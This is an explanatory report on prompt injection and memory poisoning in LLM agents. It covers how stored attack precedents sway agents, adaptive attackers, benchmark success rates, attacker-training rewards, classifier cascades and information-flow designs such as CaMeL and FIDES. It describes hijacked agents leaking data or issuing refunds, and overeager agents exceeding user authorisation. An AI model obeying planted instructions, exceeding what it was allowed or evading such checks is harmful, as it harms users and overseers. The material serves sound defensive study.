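Memories may mislead a model even when no attacker planted them. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that harmless experience can weaken an agent's refusals in high-risk situations, as harmless retrieved pages can.

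### When stored experiences disagree

A store may contain both good and bad precedents for the same situation. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested which an agent follows. An attacking agent messaged the target agent, asking it to install a tool that would steal a file. The target's memory held a record of a similar attack that had failed, a record of one that had succeeded, both records, or neither.

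Some messages carried a strong label marking the sender as untrusted, while others carried a weak label naming only the channel. In one group, the attacker also added a line claiming that the message came from the user. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse in 20 runs for each group and memory condition. The last column gives two results, first with the success record stored first and then with the failure record stored first.

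| Agent and label | No memory | Failed attack | Successful attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, strong label | 10% | 0% | 80% | 5% / 10% |
| Claude Code, strong label, forged line | 85% | 5% | 100% | 80% / 70% |
| OpenClaw, weak label | 55% | 20% | 95% | 80% / 90% |
| OpenClaw, strong label | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% / 5% |
| All four groups | 40.0% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% / 43.8% |

A single record of a successful attack largely cancelled the benefit of the strong label. A record of a failed attack had the opposite effect, even when the attacker forged the line from the user. An agent that saves a mistake as a success is therefore more likely to repeat it, because the record serves as a precedent.

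When the memory held both records, the failure rate in three of the four groups returned roughly to its level without memory, and the order in which the records were stored made little difference. In the OpenClaw group with the weak label, the failure rate stayed well above its starting level of 55%. The shop therefore can't assume that adding one good example will neutralise a bad one.

All these runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 20 runs per condition are too few to measure small differences. The gap between 6.2% and 81.2% is far too large to be due to chance, but the exception in the OpenClaw group is less certain.

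Many agents save only their successes, as the one in MemoryGraft does, so they have no failures to learn from. Han's results give a reason to keep records of refused attacks and failed jobs, clearly marked as such. Marking memories as untrusted may also help. In an earlier experiment that Han cites, the model refused every attack once the software did this, even when the memories included a successful attack. The effect on useful memories would need testing, since an agent that distrusts all its memories may stop benefiting from them.

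### Auditing the store and undoing the damage

Some bad records will pass every screening check. An auditor who looks at one session at a time may miss them because, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, planting a record looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read. The evidence becomes visible only when someone connects the session in which the record was planted with the one in which it was used.

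Repairing the memory takes more than finding the planted record. Suppose a stranger plants a false precedent on 1 March and the shop's staff discover it on 20 March. By then, the agent may have followed it in dozens of refunds and saved each one as a new example. Deleting the original leaves these examples in place, and the agent could repeat the error by following them.

The staff could restore a snapshot from 28 February, which would remove the copies along with almost three weeks of legitimate records. A narrower repair would follow the cycle in MemoryDojo. If the software logs which records each session retrieved, it can find every session that used the false precedent, quarantine the records those sessions saved, and then do the same for later sessions that used those records. This may quarantine some legitimate records too, but a person can review them before deleting anything.

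At least one tool, OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, offers part of this. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense* lists snapshots, rollback and quarantine among its features, and the tool also stores hashes that can reveal later changes to a record. Vectorize sells a competing product, and its comparison covers features rather than results, so it doesn't show how much of a poisoned memory a rollback would repair or how many legitimate records would be lost.

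## How well do screens and models hold up against attackers who adapt?

After the shop restores its memory from a snapshot, the stranger can still plant another record in different words. Most of the screens described so far were tested against attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can see what failed and try something else.

In several 2025 studies, including *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr and colleagues, attackers adapted their attacks to the screens being tested. They broke most of the published screens, including some whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers still consider detectors useful because they can stop the many attackers who are unsophisticated.

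"Adaptive" has two meanings in this research. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows how the defence works from one who refines the attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. The second kind of attacker could target the shop's agent without knowing anything about its screens, by sending a ticket, seeing whether a refund arrived, and rewording the ticket if it didn't.

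### Why a fixed test overstates protection

Suppose the shop tests a detector on 100 known injections and it misses two. The attack success rate is 2%, which is a fair estimate if attackers choose from the same list at random. But an attacker who works through the list will find the two that get past the detector and then send only those, which raises the success rate to 100% even though the detector hasn't changed. An attacker who can write new injections isn't limited to the list.

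Fixed tests also go out of date. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing and safety, Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attack patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones. A test also can't show which new models are more resistant once they all score near the maximum. Anthropic has stopped reporting one older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

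### The Gray Swan benchmark

The shop might not need to screen tool outputs for planted instructions if models learned to ignore them on their own. Much of the recent evidence on how well models do this comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers.

The attacks come from a competition in which people tried to hijack leading models in 28 scenarios, with the models acting as agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer through its screen. A successful attack made the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment the user hadn't intended. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well from one model to another.

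The benchmark estimates an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a given number of attempts. The first two columns of figures below are Anthropic's results, and the last is a calculation explained in the next part.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | 15 equal, independent attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
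| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. Muse Spark was the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. The rate for Luna, the least resistant version of GPT-5.6, was 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so safeguards don't explain Opus 5's lead.

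This is still a fixed list of attacks, however. The competitors developed them against other models, and nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 responded. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model was one of the competition's targets. The difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough to take seriously, but both rates would probably be higher if people developed attacks against those models directly.

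### Why 15 attempts give 2.0% and not 3.0%

If every attempt had the same chance of success $p$, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.002$ and $k = 15$, the formula gives $1-0.998^{15}$, or about 3.0%, while the measured figure for Opus 5 was 2.0%. Rounding might account for most of this difference, since the true one-attempt rate could be as low as 0.15%, for which the formula gives 2.2%. But rounding can't explain the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the formula gives 37.6% and the measured figure was 20.0%.

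A likelier explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario $i$ has its own chance of success $p_i$, the average over $n$ scenarios is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This is never higher than the figure the first formula gives for the average $p$, and it is lower whenever the scenarios differ and $k$ is more than 1. Further attempts add nothing to the score in an easy scenario where the attacker has already succeeded, or in one where no attempt can succeed.

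In a hypothetical example, 6% of attacks on a model succeed in one scenario and none succeed in the other 29. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds in the weak scenario about 60% of the time ($1-0.94^{15}$), which averages to 2.0% over all 30 scenarios. Many other patterns would give the same two averages, so this example doesn't show how the weaknesses of Opus 5 are distributed.

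The attempts may also fail for the same reason. If a model has learned to recognise one trick, 15 rewordings of it are likely to fail together, so they test the model less thoroughly than 15 different tricks would.

In an earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Calculating from the one-attempt rate would therefore have overestimated attackers' success in the average scenario, slightly at ten attempts and greatly at 100.

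The published averages of 0.2% and 2.0% might also have understated the risk for a particular agent. If the shop's refund agent resembled the weak scenario in the invented example, its owner would face a 6% risk per attempt and a 60% risk over 15 attempts.

### What a rate of 0.2% means at scale

The 0.2% is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and most tool outputs contain no attack. Suppose a company's agents read 10 million tool outputs a day, and one in 100,000 contains an injection as strong as those in the benchmark. That makes 100 attacks a day. At a 0.2% success rate, one succeeds about every five days, and at 3.1%, about three succeed every day. If one output in 1,000 contains such an injection, the agents face 10,000 attacks a day, of which about 20 succeed at the lower rate and 310 at the higher.

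These figures apply when attacks are spread over many different situations. But Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public page or in a shared document can reach every agent that processes it. A low average success rate can therefore occur alongside a few very large incidents. If a million agents read the same page, an average of 0.2% would mean 2,000 hijacked agents. In the example with 30 scenarios, however, the page would hijack about 60,000 agents if it matched the weak scenario and none if it matched any other.

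However, most real injections are probably weaker than the benchmark's, which the testers selected because they worked on several models. Test attackers also know the scenario and can submit many suspicious tickets without having their account blocked, advantages that real attackers often lack.

### The newest models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection. Its predecessor resisted 96.23%, so Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth as high. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra. This is good evidence that the training worked against attacks of that kind, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

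OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 because the tests were different. OpenAI's used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, while Anthropic's used 1,130. The choice of test matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% in OpenAI's and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Astra also had safeguards enabled in Gray Swan's test, while the Claude models had none. The 0.21% from OpenAI's internal tests is likewise not comparable with the 0.2% for Opus 5.

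In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and left a message board for them to find, with instructions to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of cases and Astra in none, though Astra interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, but the messages didn't change in response to what Astra did.

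Anthropic's models have continued to improve too, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for two later models. The *FrontierBreach* benchmark covers several of the most recent models together. It comes from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with one of the defences described earlier. The company took professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks based on ones its staff had found in real systems. Each case had five attempts, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

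| Model | Attack success | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |

The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models overlap heavily, so their order means little. GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly worse than all of them, and 91.4% of the attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5, the least resistant model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and set out to build a benchmark that leading models fail, so its rates shouldn't be taken as typical of what agents face, but they do show that each of these models can still be hijacked during realistic work.

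### With and without product safeguards

The shop's owner would use a model inside a product, which may add its own screens. Many of Anthropic's products run screens called probes, which check a tool's output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Some also offer an "auto mode" that adds a classifier to block dangerous tool calls.

Anthropic measured the effect of the probes on coding agents with Shade, an attack system from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and human advice. Shade attacked each of 40 scenarios 200 times. The table shows the share of the 8,000 attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded. All three models used extended reasoning.

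| Model | Without safeguards | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 23 of 40 | 2.09% / 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 13 of 40 | 0.18% / 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 7 of 40 | 0.09% / 5 of 40 |

Upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced successful attacks more than adding probes to Opus 4.8 did. Probes still helped with Opus 5, stopping about two thirds of the attacks that got past the model.

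Here too, the scenarios varied widely in difficulty. If all 40 had been equally hard, an attacker with a 0.56% chance of success per attempt would have broken Opus 5 in about 27 of them within 200 attempts, but the attacker succeeded in only 13. Opus 4.8 resisted all 200 attempts in 17 scenarios, even though 7% of attempts against it succeeded overall.

Shade is closer to a real adaptive attacker than a fixed list of attacks is. But Anthropic tested the new models with a version that had trained on these scenarios against earlier models, so the results don't show what Shade could do after training against Opus 5 itself. In the past, Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack its latest model directly, but it hadn't yet set up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the system card.

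Results in one setting don't carry over to another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, without safeguards and over 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

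For web browsing, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights an attack success rate of zero over 129 scenarios, but that result depends on auto mode. Without the added safeguards, the rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and only 0.93% for Sonnet 5, which had done worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Even with the safeguards, a true rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly produce no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, if those were a random sample of real ones.

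In an older browser test by Anthropic, adding safeguards lowered the attack success rate more than switching to a newer model did. The test used an attacker that combines many techniques known to work. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% for the newer Opus 4.5. With Anthropic's improved safeguards, it was 2.0% and 1.4%.

Adaptive attackers also target safeguards. In a 2026 post, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison remarked on how much faith Anthropic was placing in auto mode, which it had recently made the default in its coding agent. OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5.

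### How developers train resistance

The models have improved largely through adversarial training, in which developers attack their own agent and train it on the attacks that work. Early versions used fixed templates or injections written by hand. These didn't vary enough, so developers now train a second model to write the attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes the company's attacker. OpenAI had found that human attackers couldn't keep up with the development of its models, and that its latest models already did very well on the usual tests. It therefore trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. When GPT-Red finds weaknesses in a model, OpenAI can train the model to resist those attacks before releasing it widely.

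He and colleagues explain in more detail how such an attacker learns. For each harmful goal, it writes a group of candidate injections. The software places each one in a simulated tool output, runs the agent, and gives the candidate a reward $r$ of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. It then calculates

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two candidates out of eight succeed, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ about 0.43, so $A$ is 1.73 for the two that worked and −0.58 for the rest. Training makes the attacker more likely to write texts like the first two. The developer saves every successful injection and later trains the agent on the collection.

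This reward does not favour new attacks over old ones. An attacker that discovers it can fool the agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished gets the full reward every time it uses that trick.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

He et al. tested whether a more successful attacker gives the developer better training material. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDyn, the benchmark that includes helpful third-party instructions. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33.39% and collected 4,282.

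The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when nobody had tampered with the data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the attacked task and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's.

They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that were new to the agents, two of which repeatedly rewrote the injection for about 250 attempts. The table gives the number of cases hijacked by whichever attack did best, followed by benign utility. Before training, benign utility was 62% for Qwen and 40% for Llama.

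| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 / 55% | 19 of 40 / 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 / 49% | 5 of 40 / 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 / 30% | 11 of 40 / 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 / 15% | 8 of 40 / 16% |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models but gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. This is thin evidence that a larger collection does harm, because three of the four differences amount to one or two cases. For Llama, the collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections, so there was little reason to expect a difference. Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team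 may be finding the same prompt injection*). The results do support the weaker claim that thousands of extra successful attacks may bring no extra protection.

The low hijacking rates are less impressive alongside the utility figures. After imitation training, Llama completed only about 15% of ordinary tasks. An agent that gives up on most tasks is harder to hijack, but it isn't much use to the shop. A model can simply refuse an ordinary harmful request, but an agent that reads a poisoned ticket has to ignore the instruction to issue a refund and still summarise the complaint.

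He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept rewording the same few tricks. Both tools have features to encourage variety, but these features measure differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE, their own system, measures variety by method. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The software turns the descriptions into vectors and looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. For each new injection it then estimates a score $E$ between 0 and 1 for how fully the known strategies explain it. The attacker earns an extra reward of

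$$r_{\mathrm{cov}}=s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack with an $E$ of 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, and one with an $E$ of 0.2 earns 0.8. The software rebuilds the set of strategies at intervals, so a new trick stops earning much once the set includes it.

To check their explanation, the researchers tested how well the strategies in each collection explained a family of attacks that none of the tools had seen. For Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's collection and stopped improving early for PISmith's, but reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE's. These results fit the idea that RL-Hammer and PISmith had stopped finding new methods, although they rest on one family of attacks and a language model's ratings.

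PIPETTE also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. A single reward at the end of a job can't show whether the agent failed by obeying the injection or by stopping too soon, so the training also gives feedback on individual tokens.

Zorz reports that after training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections still succeeded in up to four of the 40 difficult cases (10%) across the three models tested this way. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training.

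### What this training leaves out

Training an agent to ignore instructions in tool outputs could make it ignore useful ones, such as a checkout page's request to log in. PIPETTE's training tasks include such helpful instructions, which should reduce the risk. But He and colleagues measured the results on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, neither of which is designed to test whether an agent still follows helpful instructions.

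False facts are a separate problem, because the reward in this training depends on whether the agent carries out a task set by the attacker. The page with the false 24-hour refund deadline contains no task from the attacker. An agent that reads it and tells the customer she is too late has used the retrieved data to answer the user's question, which the training rewards. This may be why GPT-5.5, in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, became much better at resisting planted instructions but not at doubting false updates.

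Bad stored examples get past screens for a similar reason. An agent that copies an example in which a clerk skipped the order-number check is still doing the task its user gave it.

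## How are checks combined, what do they cost, and what limits the damage when they miss?

Companies that deploy agents expect some injections to get past the model and its screens, so they combine several checks and limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### Three deployed stacks

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini handles emails and files in Google Workspace. Google first trains the model to resist injections. When a user asks about an email thread, classifiers look for planted instructions and remove the emails they judge malicious. Gemini also receives reminders, placed around the remaining content, to keep to the user's task. Once Gemini has written its answer, ordinary software blocks images from outside addresses, which EchoLeak used against Copilot, and removes links flagged as unsafe by Google's Safe Browsing service.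 Risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, may need the user's confirmation, and users are notified when a defence has stopped something.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that a central policy engine holds the fixed rules, including limits on how Gemini may chain tools. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a classifier. Google also tests each improvement by simulating attacks with and without it, but neither post gives the success rates.

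Microsoft designs its systems so that an injection can succeed without causing harm. It marks outside text and runs a classifier over it, and it lets customers restrict which files Copilot can read or summarise. It also blocks known ways of sending data out, such as images and certain links. The user has to approve an action when neither detection nor a fixed rule is enough.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, but users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement. A fixed list lets the agent read files, search them and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that can block them. Separately, the probe on tool outputs adds a warning for the agent when it finds something that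 looks like an injection.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. An instruction planted in a tool output therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to get an action approved. But the classifier also can't check whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. After a block, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and prompts a person for input.

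| Product | Probabilistic layers | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Model training, content classifiers, reminders in the prompt | No outside images, removal of unsafe links, limits on chaining tools, required confirmations |
| Microsoft's Copilot products | Safety instructions, marking of outside text, injection classifier | Access permissions, blocked routes for sending data out |
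| Claude Code in auto mode | Probe on tool outputs, classifier on actions | List of actions allowed without a check, limit on repeated blocks |

A fixed rule can still depend on an uncertain judgement. Google's software always removes a link that Safe Browsing flags, but Safe Browsing may miss a new malicious site. Software can also show a confirmation box every time, but the user may not read it.

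### A million tool outputs and ten attacks

Suppose a company's agents read a million tool outputs a day, of which ten contain an injection. The company runs a detector that catches 95% of injections and has a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day it produces

$$10\times0.95=9.5\ \text{true alarms}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 999{,}990\times0.01\approx10{,}000\ \text{false alarms}$$

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Spending 30 seconds on each alarm would take staff 83 hours a day, full-time work for more than ten people. They would also dismiss about a thousand harmless outputs for every attack, so they might well dismiss the attack too.

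Catching more attacks hardly changes this, because a detector that caught all ten would find only one more attack every two days and raise just as many false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 105,000 harmless outputs.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software responds. If it discards every flagged output, about 10,000 outputs a day never reach the agents, and some tasks will fail. A warning like the one Claude Code adds is much less disruptive, because the agent can still use the text. But it gives less protection, since the model might follow the injected instructions despite the warning.

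### A cheap check before a stronger one

The company can run a slower, more accurate check on only the outputs that the first one flags. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly labels 2% of the harmless outputs as attacks.

| Per day | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| First check, then second | 8.55 | 1.45 | 200 |

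Now about one alarm in 24 is real, and a person could review them all in under two hours, but the number of missed attacks has nearly tripled. The second check can't recover anything the first one let through, and it wrongly clears some of what the first one caught, so developers usually set the first check to flag too much.

Suppose the first check takes 20 milliseconds and the second takes two seconds and costs 100 times as much. If the second check runs only on the 1% of outputs that the first one flags, the two together cost twice as much as the first check alone, and the average delay is 40 milliseconds per output. An agent that reads 50 outputs in one job would wait about two seconds, compared with 100 seconds if every output went through the second check.

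These figures assume the second check is as accurate on outputs the first one flags as it is on other outputs. But if a harmless text looks enough like an attack for one check to flag it, the other may flag it too.

Anthropic uses this arrangement for actions in auto mode. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. The second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation because the two prompts are almost identical.

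| Test set | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through roughly two and a half to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. It also doesn't measure resistance to injection, because the agent in those cases was overeager, not under attack. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

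### Separating reading from acting

Other designs assume that a planted instruction will get past every filter, and try to prevent it from controlling anything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind these designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

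The most restrictive design never shows the model any tool output. The shop's assistant could choose from a fixed list of responses, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, without reading the order record. A planted delivery note couldn't influence the assistant, but the assistant couldn't answer questions about the delivery.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is less restrictive. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. Suppose the manager wants a summary of a stranger's ticket by email. The privileged model calls the quarantined one to summarize the ticket, and ordinary software stores the result under a name such as SUMMARY. The privileged model then sends the software a command to email SUMMARY to the manager, without receiving its contents. If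 the ticket includes an order to issue a refund, that order reaches only the quarantined model, which has no refund tool.

An agent can also set its plan before it reads any outside content. For the same request, the plan would be to read the ticket, summarise it and email the summary to the manager. The software carries out only these steps, so text in the ticket can't add a refund, but it can still change what the summary says.

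*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish what such designs guarantee. It compares a real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys an injection. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one. This standard permits intended disclosures, such as a calendar assistant telling anyone who asks when its owner is free.

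According to one of the theorems, any fixed plan is secure in this sense if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. This holds whatever the text contains, provided that each injection triggers only one call and that secret data doesn't affect when the model obeys it. If the software withdraws the tools only after the agent has read an email, an injection in that email can call them first. The theorem covers only leaks, not other harmful actions.

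Dongol also shows why the software should tie an approval to the exact recipient and text. If the manager approves a reply to a customer and the software records this as permission to send one email, a hijacked agent could use that permission to send private data before the real reply goes out. Even with the stricter approval, an attacker who can time the messages might learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

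### Tracking where values come from

A fixed plan prevents new tool calls, but the planned calls can still contain false values. For example, if the plan is to email a report to the address in a supplier's message, whoever wrote the message chooses who receives the report.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by tracking data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the records of the values involved. In the example, the records would show that the address came from an outsider and that only staff may read the report, so the interpreter could refuse to send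 the report. According to TechSpot, it can also ask the user.

An ordinary sandbox can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email at all, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

Microsoft researchers built a similar system called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested on AgentDojo. Each piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces inherits the strictest combination. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people allowed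 to read both:

$$\{\text{Alex},\text{Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex},\text{Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

The software therefore won't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. The rule prevents this leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

FIDES can also give the planning model a small amount of information about untrusted text. For example, the quarantined model may answer only yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. A one-word answer can't carry an instruction to do something else, although the sender can still influence the answer.

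With GPT-4o and no checks on labels, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none did, once Costa and colleagues had excluded cases that the benchmark counted as successes although they broke no policy. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
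| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In three of the four areas, FIDES recovered much of the task completion that an ordinary agent lost to the checks, but it still completed only about half the banking and Slack tasks. More than 40% of tasks in these two areas require the agent to see what a tool returns before deciding what to do next, compared with 10% in travel and 5% in office work. FIDES did not recover much in travel because the policy already allowed most of the tools the tasks needed, and GPT-4o often had trouble using FIDES's stored variables. The reasoning model o1 handled them better.

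Separation can make an agent useless when its next step depends on outside instructions. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with three models on AgentDyn, where every task includes such a step. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks either. The researchers were testing a rival defence and used small, cheap models that may have struggled to write CaMeL's programs, so the result probably understates what CaMeL can do with a stronger model.

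Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a similar problem, because they can't know in advance which windows will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL cost $5.40 and FIDES $76.07 on 17 such tasks, with five attempts allowed for each. Most of CaMeL's cost came from the planning model, which had to write long plans covering every situation that might arise. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a CaMeL-style agent used about a fifth as many tokens per successful run as an unprotected one. But it succeeded on only a few tasks, so this doesn't show that it would use fewer tokens on the same work.

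Developers can already try labels in FIDES, which Microsoft released in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger's report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The agent may be fooled into reading the file, but the file's contents are labelled "private", so the software blocks the public comment or asks a person. Microsoft has also added experimental support to GitHub's command-line coding agent, though only for some of its tools.

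### Auditing each action

ActGuard is meant to keep injections from controlling an agent without holding the agent to a fixed plan. Each time the agent calls a tool, it also names one to three tools it expects to use next. If the next call uses a different tool, the agent may have found a good reason to change course, or an injection may have redirected it. Before that call runs, ActGuard looks for the text that caused the change.

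The software splits earlier tool outputs into short passages and picks the five most relevant to the proposed call. It hides each passage in turn and measures how the model's preferences change:

$$\Delta(s)=\frac{1}{|f|}\ln\frac{P(f\mid H)}{P(f\mid H\setminus s)}-\frac{1}{|g|}\ln\frac{P(g\mid H)}{P(g\mid H\setminus s)}$$

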